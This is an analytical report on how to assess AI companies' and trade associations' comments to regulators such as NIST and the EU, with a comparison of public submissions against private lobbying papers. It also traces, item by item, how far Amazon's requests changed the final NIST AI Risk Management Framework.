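NIST's main 2024 draft on generative AI gave respondents a numbered list of actions for managing the risks of systems such as chatbots. It marked more than 315 of these actions as "foundational", meaning the minimum an organisation should do. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) responded with seven recommendations on behalf of nearly 400 member companies.

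Some of these are at level 3. SIIA asked NIST to group the draft's twelve risks under the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in NIST's earlier framework, and supplied a table doing so for every risk except the environmental one. It also asked NIST to present third-party audits as suggestions instead of foundational actions.

The appendix is harder to rate. It lists 54 entries by their code in the draft and gives five general reasons for revising them, including technical feasibility and the burden of implementation. But SIIA did not match reasons to entries or propose a change to any of them. An official would know exactly where to look but would have to guess what was wrong. On the four-level scale, a request gets credit only if it is precise about both the place in the draft and the change requested.

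SIIA offered no replacement wording, although Amazon had offered some for NIST's earlier framework. Having a draft to correct therefore does not guarantee level 4. Only half of the claim about exemptions and obligations can be tested against SIIA's comments, because they mostly ask for lighter or better-targeted recommendations and propose no new obligation for SIIA's members.

### What researchers have measured

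No published study appears to have scored AI companies' submissions for specificity and compared their requests for relief with the duties they accept. Some studies have measured something similar in other settings.

Cuéllar coded 172 comments on a US Treasury rule on law enforcement access to financial records. Each comment's sophistication score was its length in pages multiplied by how many of four signs of sophistication it showed. One sign was proposing an explicit change to the rule. More than 70% of the comments came from individuals worried about privacy, but the Treasury did not mention privacy when it explained the final rule. It did make several changes that businesses and their representatives had requested. This is consistent with officials rewarding precision, but many of the individuals objected to the statute itself, which the Treasury had no power to repeal.

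On a much larger scale, Spangher and colleagues found that about 30% of comments on US rules were technical, for example because they addressed specific provisions or cited statutes. They also found that agencies sometimes adopt commenters' wording, which is a reason to supply it. When a comment matched a provision that an agency had added to its final rule, the agency had directly adopted the commenter's language in 26% of cases, compared with 10.8% for provisions it had modified. These percentages cover only comments already matched to a change, so a typical comment has a much lower chance. When people checked a sample of the cases labelled as direct adoption, they confirmed 80% of them.

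Vague obligations also appear outside consultations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that some of the companies' pledges were vague in intent, with language such as "protect children". Only the pledge on public reporting gave the public a way to verify what a company had done. The White House accepted that wording, though, so the companies are not solely responsible for it.

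### Citations as another kind of precision

A respondent can also be precise about evidence by citing the study, statute or web page that supports a claim. Tran and colleagues counted these citations in the comments they had kept and sorted them into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites. Their regression, which controls for comment length and accounts for differences between dockets and repeated comments from the same organisation, predicts about four citations in a business comment of typical length.

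| Commenter | Citations compared with business, at equal length | Types of source, compared with business |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 times | Fewer of every type |
| Trade associations | 1.67 times | Legal sources 3.33 times, government resources 2.29 times |
| Government bodies | 2.15 times | Research 5.57 times, government resources 3.41 times |
| Civil society | 2.32 times | At least twice as many of every type |
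| Universities | 2.40 times | Research about 8 times |

Businesses mostly cited websites. The model predicts 32 government resources, 17 research articles and 6 legal sources for every 100 websites in a business comment. Trade associations cited research at about the same rate as firms but cited far more legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms rely on informal sources and leave legal argument to their associations. That would help explain why a company's own submission can look thin, but the researchers did not test the idea by linking associations to their members.

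Tran and colleagues see little support in these results for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. If comments were, business should supply more technical information and cite more formal literature than other commenters, and it did neither. They do not conclude that industry lacks influence, since industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. They add that citing so little evidence conflicts with industry's own calls for "evidence-based policymaking".

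Spangher and colleagues interpret their data on all kinds of US rules the opposite way, as confirming information capture at scale. Industry comments made mainly economic arguments in 63% of cases, and law firms made mainly legal ones in 67%, while individuals' arguments were spread across many themes. Agencies must address both economic and legal arguments. The two studies measure different things, the number of citations and the type of argument, and a firm can argue about costs at length without citing anything. But a company would naturally write about its costs whether or not it hoped to control the agency. Neither measure shows that officials lost control of a decision.

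Tran and colleagues found that 55.8% of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited themselves at least once, with no reliable difference between businesses and other types of commenter. They had expected businesses to cite themselves more, because earlier research had found that food companies did. The top 5%, or 38 commenters, made 54.8% of all self-citations. They were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. On this evidence, the risk of capture through comments comes from a few organisations that repeatedly introduce their own work, rather than from industry as a whole.

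Business did stand out when it cited its own research. Of those citations, 64.1% went to preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed, compared with 48.6% for civil society and 38.5% for universities. The business figure rests on only 117 citations, and the researchers present it as a direction for further study. Preprints are also normal in AI research. They made up 41.9% of all citations to research, and the share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. According to the paper's discussion, business commenters "most often refer to their own research", but its own table shows that universities did so most often, at 40.3% of the works they cited against 15.6% for business.

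Citation counts have serious limits as a measure of precision. Tran and colleagues did not examine why commenters cited a source, what the websites contained or how the citations affected officials. A company that reports its own costs without a footnote scores nothing, even if its figures are the most useful in the file. Counts can also undervalue sources that are cited. Anthropic's footnotes contain eight sources, five of them by the company or its chief executive. One of the five is the technical report containing the test results that counted against its own model. A count would treat this report as a self-citation, and probably as a website, just like a marketing page. Yet a developer is the natural source for tests of its own product, and US and British government institutes also took part in this testing.

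### Other reasons to be vague

A broad question tends to get broad answers. The National Science Foundation welcomed comments on any relevant AI policy topic, listed 20 examples and set a limit of 15 pages. OpenAI used all 15 and put 44 of its 47 requests in the last ten, which left less than a quarter of a page for each. But the foundation's notice also encouraged "concrete AI policy actions", and Anthropic used only ten pages, so it had room for more detail on testing. The breadth of the question also doesn't explain why one firm is exact about procurement and vague about universities in the same document.

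Trade associations have a different difficulty, because their members may want opposite things. SIIA represents companies that build AI models and companies that only use them. It pointed out that many users could not feasibly document data sources and that many designers could not feasibly monitor a product after release, then asked NIST to decide who should do what. Any detailed division of the work would have moved a burden from some of its members to others, which may be why it did not propose one. Carvão and colleagues found the US Chamber of Commerce taking a similar middle position on exports in 2025. It supported targeted controls but warned against "excessively burdensome requirements", without settling the dispute between firms that wanted tighter controls and firms that wanted looser ones. A vague passage in an association's submission may therefore reflect a disagreement among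 its members, which readers can look for in the members' own submissions.

Sometimes nobody knows the right number. The diffusion rule let buyers in middle-ranking countries order up to about 1,700 H100s, which are powerful AI chips, without review. Anthropic wanted a lower limit because of the risk of smuggling, but wrote that finding the best one would require a full analysis. It proposed that a named government committee set the limit. That answer is more useful to an official than an invented number. Uncertainty is a weaker excuse when a firm doesn't say what evidence would settle the matter or who should judge it. Anthropic's testing duty falls in between, since it at least left the decision to the government.

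Lawyers can also remove detail, particularly when a firm is being sued. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a copyright exemption, yet all four of its copyright requests are at level 2. It asked the government to watch domestic debates and litigation, "weighing in where fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk", and did not ask Congress to change the law. Since OpenAI argues that training is already fair use, asking for a new exemption could suggest that existing law is not enough, and opponents could quote the request in court. This motive is inferred, but the passage is a clear exception to the claim that firms are exact about the exemptions they want.

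Firms have another reason for caution when their submissions will be published, as in the EU's 2024 consultations. The National Science Foundation required every respondent to declare that its document contained no confidential business information, so exact costs and test results may appear only in confidential papers. If a passage is probably vague because of a lawsuit, the firm's court filings are a better guide, because the firm has to state its full legal position there.

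## Checking public submissions against private lobbying

Companies do much of their lobbying through letters, meetings and papers that are not made public at the time. Consultations also close long before legislators finish negotiating. The Council first added general-purpose AI to the draft AI Act in November 2021, according to *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. By then the Commission had finished collecting feedback on its proposal, so companies took their objections directly to officials.

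A submission is often an opening position, written partly for readers outside government. Private papers can show which points mattered most to the company and what it would settle for.

### An order of work

An analyst should first note the submission's date and recipient, the product it concerns and the demands it contains, then record the same four facts for every private document. The sources work best in the order below because each helps with the next. A register shows which firms are lobbying on a law, and a meeting record gives the date needed for a precise document request.

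| Source | What it supplies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby registers | Who lobbies, on which law and sometimes for what | Most arguments and individual contacts |
| Meeting records | Who met whom, and when | What they discussed; meetings that nobody had to report |
| Access-to-documents requests | Emails, minutes and position papers | Unrecorded conversations; MEPs' files; anything officials withhold |
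| Leaked papers | Texts from closed negotiations | Earlier and later versions; whatever the leaker kept back |

Lobbying registers vary in detail, and Germany's names the legislation a company is working on. In Deutscher Bundestag's *Einführung eines praxistauglichen Durchführungsgesetzes zum AI Act* (2026), the AI developer Aleph Alpha asks for the AI Act to be applied uniformly across the EU and with little bureaucracy. In another entry (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), the French developer Mistral describes its general lobbying as promoting AI in business and the public sector, a description that would fit almost any position.

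Meeting records had large gaps while the EU was negotiating the Act. Only the MEPs leading work on a law had to report their meetings, and Schyns found that some did so only after the researchers contacted them. Assistants did not have to report meetings, and neither did diplomats in the Council. One assistant told Schyns that successful lobbyists prefer to meet assistants because assistants do the drafting.

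EU Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public a right to documents held by the EU institutions. Verheecke's successful request, *Meeting between Werner Stengg and Mistral AI on the AI Act*, named a Commission official, a company and a date. Such requests cannot reveal what lobbyists discussed with MEPs, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). To get papers sent to the Council, the group asked the Swedish government instead. A successful request can still return an incomplete file, as Veale found when the attachments were missing.

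Leaks can fill some of these gaps. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (October 2022) made public an unofficial position paper in which US officials called risk-management duties for all general-purpose providers "technically difficult and in some cases impossible". Three months earlier, Google had told the Commission that similar requirements would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". The resemblance suggests which further documents to request, though it does not prove coordination.

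### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels. According to the official record, they were concerned that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. That September, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper. It became public on 20 June 2023, when TIME published it with an article by Perrigo (2023), *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. Parliament had adopted its position on the Act six days earlier.

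In the paper, OpenAI made five main requests:

- The Council's draft exempted providers of general-purpose systems that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had sufficient reason to expect misuse. OpenAI wanted to delete the "unless" clause. A provider would instead keep the exemption if it also assessed the possibility of misuse periodically and took reasonable steps against it.
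- A draft in Parliament made a system high-risk if its text could falsely pass as human writing. OpenAI wanted to drop this and rely on the Act's separate duty to disclose AI-generated content.
- Providers should be able to make safety updates without a new conformity assessment, unless they could reasonably expect the change to cause harm. If harm emerged later, they would have to undo the update and have it assessed.
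- The high-risk entries for education and employment should cover decisions about people, but not tools that help someone draft exam questions or job descriptions.
- Officials should be able to add high-risk uses quickly, and to remove those that had proved to be low-risk.

OpenAI agreed that AI used to make hiring decisions, or as a main input to them, should be high-risk. It did not ask to be left out of the Act or for a voluntary code to replace it. The exemption it proposed would have come with conditions, and its argument for them was reasonable, because the Council's wording could reward a company for not looking for misuse. But the paper contains no proposal for licensing or for any stricter rule on more capable models.

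The first and fourth requests included replacement wording, the most specific of the four levels. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic proposed replacement wording in their public answers to the US government in 2025. This fits the idea that firms save exact drafting for private lobbying, but OpenAI may also have been more specific in 2022 because it had a draft to amend.

### OpenAI's public calls for regulation

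| Date | Audience | Systems concerned | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | EU officials, privately | Mainly GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E | Conditional exemption from high-risk duties |
| May 2023 | US Congress | The most powerful AI systems | A government agency should license them |
| May 2023 | Reporters in London | OpenAI's services in the EU | It might leave if it could not comply with the Act; later withdrawn |
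| June 2023 | US telecommunications agency NTIA | Future generations of the most capable models | Registration and licensing |

Perrigo presented the paper as evidence that OpenAI lobbied to weaken the Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, toured the world calling for regulation. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused to have them set as a legal minimum. His criticism is only partly fair, because the proposed conditions would have written some of those practices into law, though without requiring anyone outside the company to check them before release.

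OpenAI's spokesperson replied that policymakers had requested the paper, that it concerned "the then-draft", and that the Act had since "evolved substantially". The company also said it had supported the later creation of a separate category for foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks). In its reply, OpenAI did not dispute what the paper asked for, but the timing matters because it wrote the paper before ChatGPT existed and nine months before the US submission.

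The two positions are compatible, since a company can believe that GPT-3 needs no special rules and that a much more powerful successor needs a licence. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) supports licensing for "future generations" of models, and tentatively suggests that developers "could be required" to obtain a licence. OpenAI had privately sought to narrow a bill that would have covered products it was already selling. It then publicly supported a rule that nobody had drafted, for models that did not yet exist. Someone who heard only the public statements would have overestimated how much regulation it wanted in the near term.

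Parliament's 2023 text did not include the clause on human-like writing. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group. But Google and Microsoft were also lobbying against high-risk status for general-purpose systems, so OpenAI's paper may not have caused the change.

### What Google, Microsoft and Meta told officials

Google's private position on responsibility for AI systems was close to its public one, so the public record is a good guide to what it wanted. In April 2022, a Google vice-president told a conference that responsibility needed to be "better distinguished" between providers, deployers and users. In a July paper that Schyns obtained from the Commission, Google wrote more bluntly that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk". Its 2025 submission in the US took the same position.

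Microsoft's position changed during the negotiations. In an open letter in autumn 2022, it saw "no need" for a specific section on general-purpose AI in the Act. By autumn 2023, according to papers that Sweden released to Corporate Europe Observatory, it welcomed Parliament's "more targeted approach" to foundation models, but still wanted to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. On 13 October it argued for covering only the most capable models, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for them. Corporate Europe Observatory takes this as a sign of inside information, and the dates support that reading. The 2022 letter alone would not have shown how far Microsoft was willing to move.

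Meta sent governments a 134-page table in the format the negotiators used, with its own wording for dozens of articles beside the three institutions' versions. All three companies opposed a requirement that developers disclose the copyrighted material they had trained on. Microsoft called the requirement "disproportionate and burdensome", and Meta argued that the Act was the wrong place to regulate copyright.

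Private evidence can also show who is behind a public letter. In a September 2022 letter, BSA, a software association that Microsoft co-founded, urged the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI. The head of the European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of its small members to sign, and that the alliance had advised them not to. Allied for Startups signed. Its sponsors include Google, Microsoft and Meta, though it says they have no vote and that it forms its positions with its member associations.

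Corporate Europe Observatory chooses its quotations to support a campaign, and its claim that lobbying caused particular changes needs separate testing. But it published the Swedish documents in full, so readers can check the quotations in context.

### How often officials met industry

| Officials and period | Meetings on AI | With companies and trade associations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPs, 2019 to 16 January 2023 | 1,012 | 565 | 56% |
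| MEPs, 1 January to 12 October 2023 | 277 | 185 | 67%, published as 66% |
| Senior Commission officials, 2023 until autumn | 97 | 84 | 87%, published as 86% |
| Senior Commission officials, "2023" | Not given | Not given | 78% |

The first row comes from Schyns and the next two from *Byte by byte*. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) published the 78% in an article the following March, without a count or a method. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the figures cover different periods. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) gives the 86% as the share "this year", before the year was over, and the 78% may cover all twelve months. For example, if officials held 30 more meetings by December and half were with industry, the total would be 99 out of 127, or 78%. The group could also have reached 78% by reclassifying eight of the original 97 meetings.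 The figure of 84 out of 97 is the better one to cite, with its period, because others can check it.

The press release from Corporate Europe Observatory (2023) describes the MEP figure as covering meetings on the AI Act, but the researchers counted any meeting whose title or related field mentioned AI. None of the figures show what people discussed, and a short courtesy call counts as much as a drafting session. There is no agreed benchmark for a fair share of meetings. Companies and business associations make up 47% of the 17,269 organisations in the EU's lobby register, according to Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU’s ear*, but the register covers every subject, not just AI.

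Of the 277 meetings MEPs reported, 67 took place in March 2023, when Parliament's lead negotiators proposed treating systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each had four meetings that month. An analyst could use the meeting dates to look for papers the companies sent to the Commission or national governments in the same weeks.

### Patterns of capture in 100 news stories

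News reports can also reveal lobbying that consultations do not show. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and political donations to ignoring existing law and hyping technology. They found 249 instances of these in 100 articles.

Twenty-five of the articles, drawn at random from 100 that experts had collected, contained 79 instances. The other 75, which were Reuters reports published around three AI summits and the final negotiations on the AI Act, contained 170. Two people read each article independently. At first they marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles and had none in common in 35. They then discussed every disagreement and agreed on the final labels, so another team might label the articles differently.

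The results depended heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the expert-picked articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Neither figure measures how much lobbying took place, since reporters write about what they can find out and what editors consider news. The rise from about two mechanisms per Reuters article in the first two periods to three in early 2025 could reflect a change in company behaviour or in coverage.

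The definitions are also broad. Birhane and colleagues define lobbying as "Communication intended to influence decisions or create favourable positions", which would include every company submission to a consultation. Lobbying in this sense can occur without any rule changing, which falls short of regulatory capture as usually understood. They state that they do not measure the extent of capture or test whether the mechanisms affected regulation.

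A sample of news stories can show that a tactic exists and which arguments accompany it. The most common arguments in this sample were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). An analyst could search a company's submissions and private papers for the same arguments. The sample cannot show how often companies use a tactic, whether it worked, or what reporters missed.

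### When a gap is evidence of strategy

A difference between public and private texts is good evidence of strategy if both concern the same product and rule, date from about the same time, and contain incompatible demands. An omission from the public text is also evidence if the missing fact would change how readers judge the argument. Differences in detail alone are weak evidence, because a public speech and comments on a draft article serve different purposes.

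OpenAI's statements do not meet the first standard, because the models and dates differ. A paper it sent to EU officials in May or June 2023 would be a better comparison. Microsoft's shift on foundation models followed changes in the draft AI Act. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, called for more AI regulation while in office in 2022. A year later, as an adviser to Mistral, he attacked the Act's rules on foundation models. He had changed jobs, so the contrast is weak evidence about Mistral's consistency.

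In its lobbying on the EU AI Act, Mistral argued that strict rules would prevent Europe from building its own AI industry to compete with American companies. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft at the same time. The overlap does not prove that Microsoft directed the lobbying, and compliance costs could still have been a real problem for Mistral. But officials weighing an argument about European independence had good reason to want to know about the talks, and the companies announced the deal only in February 2024, after negotiators had agreed on the Act.

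## Testing whether comments changed a text: the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

To test whether a company's request changed a text, an analyst needs the versions from before and after officials read the request, and some reason to think officials would not have made the same change anyway. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a good test case because NIST published two full drafts and the comments on them.

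### Measuring how far a text moved

The work has four steps:

1. Choose a baseline text, normally the last version that officials published before the comments arrived.
2. Place the baseline, the request and the final text on the same scale.
3. Measure whether the text moved towards the request.
4. Look for other causes of the movement.

Political scientists call the measure in step 3 preference attainment. If D is the position of the draft, F the firm's position and T the position of the final text, then:

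preference attainment = |D − F| − |T − F|

Suppose a regulator drafts a rule on testing AI systems. An analyst scores each version for stringency, from 0 (no duty to test) to 100 (outside experts must test every system before release). The draft scores 70, a firm asks for a rule that would score 20, and the final rule scores 50. The gap between the firm's position and the text falls from 50 points to 30, so the firm's preference attainment is 20 points, or 40% of the original gap.

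That figure is misleading if the firm asked for more than it wanted. A firm that asked for 20 to leave room to bargain, but would have settled for 50, got everything it wanted. Private papers can reveal such a fallback. Microsoft's 2023 papers on the EU AI Act, for example, showed how far the company was willing to move.

The formula also cannot separate the firm's influence from that of others who wanted the same change. If a consumer group asked for 50 from the start, its distance fell from 20 to 0, so it also scores 20. Ten firms that all asked for 20 would each score 20 for the same change. *Policy Influence*, a study of pressure campaigns in US rulemaking, uses text analysis to identify lobbying coalitions, which helps avoid counting the same success repeatedly.

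Officials may also have already agreed with the comments. If they had privately decided on 50 before the consultation opened, the true baseline was 50 and the comments changed nothing. The test can also miss the influence of a firm that persuaded officials to cut an unpublished draft from 90 to 70, or of one that persuaded them to keep the draft at 70, even against a campaign for 95.

The scores are judgements, and a single score for a whole document can hide changes to individual duties. Leahey argues in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* that researchers should measure change in the individual instructions that tell a regulated party what it must, must not or may do. If officials delete one duty and add another, the document's average stringency may not change, even though the firm that wanted the first duty removed got what it wanted.

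### Matching words and tracing events

Text matching is one check on the score. The analyst compares the draft with the final text, keeps only the passages that officials changed, and searches the comments for the same runs of words. A long run that appears in one comment and in the final text, but not in the draft, is good evidence that officials copied it or that they and the commenter both took it from a third document.

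*Does Access Mean Success?* (Logeart, 2024) tests whether comments changed 482 regulations that the European Commission could adopt without a vote in Parliament or the Council. The Commission publishes a draft of each regulation, takes comments for four weeks and adopts a final version. Logeart counted a comment as successful if any sequence of its words overlapped with the changed passages. Excluding those from citizens and anonymous senders, 29% of comments succeeded. Only 13% succeeded when GPT-4 judged whether the changes reflected the comment.

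The choice of test also changed which group seemed more successful. Measured by shared wording, business associations succeeded with 35% of their comments and environmental organisations with 24%. When GPT-4 assessed the comments, the rates were 15% for business associations and 21% for environmental organisations. Text matching strongly favours long comments, probably because they contain more words that can match the final text. In one of Logeart's models, doubling a comment's length multiplies its odds of success by about 2.3 under text matching and by less than 1.2 under GPT-4.

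Logeart also compared similar comments from organisations that had and had not met senior Commission officials. Organisations that had met them had 22–29% higher odds of success, which is another reason to read submissions alongside meeting records. However, the two groups may have differed in ways the data did not capture.

Process tracing is the other check. The analyst puts drafts, comments, meetings and internal documents in date order and works out what evidence each possible cause would have left. If a comment caused a change, the change should not appear in any version older than the comment, and an email or marked-up draft may mention it. If an internal draft from the week before the comment arrived already contained the new wording, that would rule out the comment as its source. Not finding such a draft would prove much less, because officials do not write everything down.

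### What studies of US rules have found

Researchers have tested these questions mostly on binding federal rules, and the studies that Tran and colleagues review have conflicting findings. Early studies found little evidence that taking part gave business disproportionate influence. With more data, Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that agencies respond to the number and content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. But studies that used computers to analyse large volumes of comments found at best weak associations between what commenters requested and what the final rules contained.

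Researchers disagree partly because they count different things as a response. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the time that an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will survive a lawsuit while keeping their freedom to decide. A company's comment may therefore be cited 30 times in a final rule without having changed it.

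This also limits what one can conclude from Kinnard (2026), who studied comments by members of Congress on rules proposed by the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, between 2010 and 2022. The SEC responded more to higher-quality comments, and no more to committee chairs and other powerful members than to other members. But Kinnard measured responsiveness by whether the SEC cited a comment in the final rule, and Love's results show how often a citation comes without a change.

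Success rates also depend on the type of request. *When Will They Listen?*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, examined rules with a large economic impact and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests that only sought clearer language led to changes more than half the time, while requests for policy changes succeeded significantly less often. A firm that asks mainly for clarifications can therefore have a high success rate without moving policy very far. Even where a text clearly moved towards business, Carpenter's caution about inferring capture still applies.

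### Amazon's requests on the second draft

NIST (2021) began work on the framework with a request for information in July of that year. It published a concept paper in December, an initial draft in March 2022 and a second draft on 18 August 2022. It accepted comments on the second draft until 29 September, held a workshop in October and published version 1.0 in January 2023.

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, is among the 76 senders that NIST lists for comments on the second draft, but it does not appear in NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). Its submission had eleven entries. Each named a passage, gave a reason and supplied wording, so all eleven rank at the top of the four-level specificity scale. Two entries made nearly the same request, leaving ten distinct requests.

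To test whether comments changed the text, this section compares NIST's second draft, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), with the final version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). ISO in the table is the international standards body.

| Subject | Second draft | Amazon's request | Version 1.0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair outcomes | AI systems can "amplify, perpetuate, or exacerbate" them | Say that this happens "without proper controls", and that "with proper controls" AI can fix them | Both phrases, with "mitigate and manage" in place of "fix" | Adopted |
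| Characteristics of trustworthy AI | A closed list | Make the list open; add that organisations must balance the characteristics according to use | List opens with "include"; balancing depends on "context of use" | Adopted |
| Society's role | Characteristics such as fairness are "connected to" social dynamics | "Influenced by" | AI systems are "influenced by" social dynamics | Adopted |
| Definition of safety | ISO definition plus a mention of "physical or psychological harm" | Restore the ISO wording | ISO wording | Adopted |
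| Views of fairness | Differ by culture and application | Add that developers and deployers may see fairness differently | Says so about every characteristic, not only fairness | Adopted and widened |
| Views of risk | No mention of roles | Developers and deployers see risk differently; the deployer must make the system trustworthy for its use | First point nearly word for word; all actors share responsibility | Partly adopted |
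| Low-risk uses | "Suggest lower prioritization" | Add that the cost of measuring qualities such as reliability may not be justified | "May suggest potentially lower prioritization"; nothing on cost | Partly adopted |
| Trade-offs | Systems should achieve "a high degree of control over risk" | Organisations should balance control of risk against aims such as performance | High-control sentence gone; balancing is among the characteristics | Partly adopted |
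| Bias | AI spreads it at a "speed and scale far beyond the traditional discriminatory practices" | Delete the comparison | AI "can potentially increase the speed and scale of biases" | Partly adopted |
| ISO standards | No separate section | Add a section and a table matching the framework to an ISO standard | No such section | Refused |

Of Amazon's ten requests, five succeeded, four succeeded in part and one failed. Counting a partial success as half gives Amazon 7 out of 10. That score alone doesn't show how much influence Amazon had, because it gives a change from "connected to" to "influenced by" the same weight as a decision about who is responsible for an AI system.

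### What Amazon gained and what it did not

Amazon's submission and NIST's final text share 21 consecutive words that are absent from the draft. The passage describes a developer "who makes AI software available, such as pre-trained models", and whose view of risk can differ from the deployer's. A text-matching program would record this as Amazon's clearest success. However, Amazon's next sentence made the deployer responsible for creating a trustworthy system for its particular use. NIST left that sentence out and wrote that all the actors involved "share responsibilities". It also warned that deployers may not recognise risks that differ from those the developer saw.

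Amazon sells AI tools that other businesses build on, so it would often have been the developer in its own example. Like Google in its 2025 submission, Amazon wanted to place more of the work on its customers. NIST accepted Amazon's description of the problem but not its division of the work. Instead, NIST kept the position from its second draft, that all actors are jointly responsible for decisions about whether and how to use AI.

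Text matching would miss the change to the definition of safety, because NIST only deleted words. The draft presented the definition as a quotation from an ISO document, but Amazon pointed out that the words about physical or psychological harm were not in the original, and NIST removed them. This looks like ordinary expert advice, since an agency should quote a standard correctly whoever notices the mistake. But the correction also changed the substance of the definition, which no longer mentions psychological harm, though it still covers danger to health. NIST could have kept the idea in the deleted words by moving it outside the quotation marks. In the same section, NIST added that risks of serious injury or death call for the most urgent attention.

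Amazon called the passage on bias alarmist and doubted its claim, given how much people have discriminated without AI. NIST dropped the comparison with human practices and inserted "potentially", but kept the point that AI can spread bias faster and more widely. In a new paragraph in version 1.0, NIST also describes AI and people as hard to compare systematically because AI systems carry out tasks differently. That difficulty would be a reason to drop the comparison even without Amazon's objection.

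The sentence on balancing comes closest to a case where officials already agreed with the comment. The second draft had said that trade-offs are always involved and that each characteristic matters more in some situations than in others. Amazon acknowledged that the draft mentioned balancing elsewhere and asked NIST to mention it earlier. NIST adopted Amazon's sentence almost as written, correcting a missing "on" and replacing "use-case" with "context of use". So Amazon probably supplied the wording for a position NIST already held.

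NIST's final sentence on low-risk uses is more cautious than its draft. Amazon wanted organisations to be able to skip costly measurements of qualities such as reliability and explainability where an AI system poses no substantial harm. NIST now mentions low-risk "use cases", a term Amazon had used, but says only that they "may" point to a lower priority. An analyst who searched for the term would find a match in a passage that moved slightly away from what Amazon wanted.

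All eleven entries concern Part 1 of the framework, which explains risk and trustworthiness. Amazon proposed no changes to Part 2, which contains the Core, a list of outcomes that organisations should achieve. The Core is the closest thing in the framework to the operative clauses of a law. NIST did change it between August and January, in both directions:

- The draft expected organisations to measure "all significant risks". In the corresponding passage, NIST now expects them to set the level of risk management according to their own risk tolerance.
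- New items cover keeping an inventory of AI systems and retiring them safely.
- The item on other companies' software and data now includes the risk of infringing intellectual property.

The first change is close to Amazon's wish for organisations to decide how much risk management a system warrants, and it probably matters more in practice than any of the five requests that NIST adopted. But Amazon had not asked for this change in the Core, so a reader who scored only Amazon's entries would miss it.

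### Who else asked

The next step is to check whether other respondents made the same requests. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies, commented in every round. Like Amazon, it asked NIST to map the framework onto the ISO standard, and it supplied an outline for doing so. It also wanted NIST to recognise that the designers of general-purpose systems have less control over their use than deployers do. IBM (2021) had raised both themes a year earlier, urging NIST to take account of existing standards work and noting that some risks arise too far downstream for developers to manage easily.

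NIST rejected the ISO section even though several firms wanted closer links to the standards. Its reasons may have been practical. The draft already listed comparisons with outside standards among the materials that anyone could contribute to a planned online resource centre, so NIST may have wanted to keep them out of the main text. Amazon's and ITI's proposals also both relied on a standard still in final draft.

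The division of roles is harder to credit to any one firm, because IBM, ITI and Amazon all argued for the general idea. NIST also wrote in the final version that developers often lack information about how others will use a system. Amazon gave that reason for its request on fairness, but IBM made a similar argument in 2021. The 21-word run is much more specific, but an analyst should still search for it in the other 75 submissions from the same round before crediting it to Amazon.

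Comparing Amazon's requests with requests it did not make shows whether NIST treated the company unusually well. Avanade, a technology consultancy, commented in the margins of the draft and mostly did not suggest replacement wording.

| Respondent | Request | Outcome in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| ITI | Add a separate function for responding to incidents | Refused, after ITI had asked in three rounds |
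| ITI | Distinguish AI systems that affect people from those that do not | Adopted in part, with a warning that the second kind can still have social effects |
| ITI | State that a risk nobody can measure is not necessarily high | Adopted, but NIST wrote "either a high or low risk" |
| IBM | Transparency should not require firms to reveal trade secrets | Adopted in substance: organisations should consider the need to protect proprietary information |
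| Avanade | Mention the security of the whole system, not only its data | Adopted |
| Avanade | Say that managing risk builds trust, not the reverse | Adopted |
| Avanade | Replace the term "privacy-enhanced" | Refused |

In response to ITI's request about measurement, NIST accepted the industry argument but removed its slant. ITI worried that officials or customers would treat missing data as a reason to halt a project. NIST agreed that failing to measure a risk does not make the risk high, but added that it does not make it low either. A text-matching program would find much of ITI's wording in the final version but would probably miss the two words that changed its effect.

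NIST accepted small corrections from Avanade's margin notes as readily as finished sentences from Amazon. It rejected changes to the framework's structure, such as a new function or section, even when a large trade association asked repeatedly. This pattern fits the Mercatus finding that agencies accept clarifications more easily than changes of substance. It also fits institutional filtering, since small corrections were easy to add to the existing draft. Capture explains the pattern less well, because NIST gave Amazon the least on responsibility and low-risk uses, where Amazon had the most to gain.

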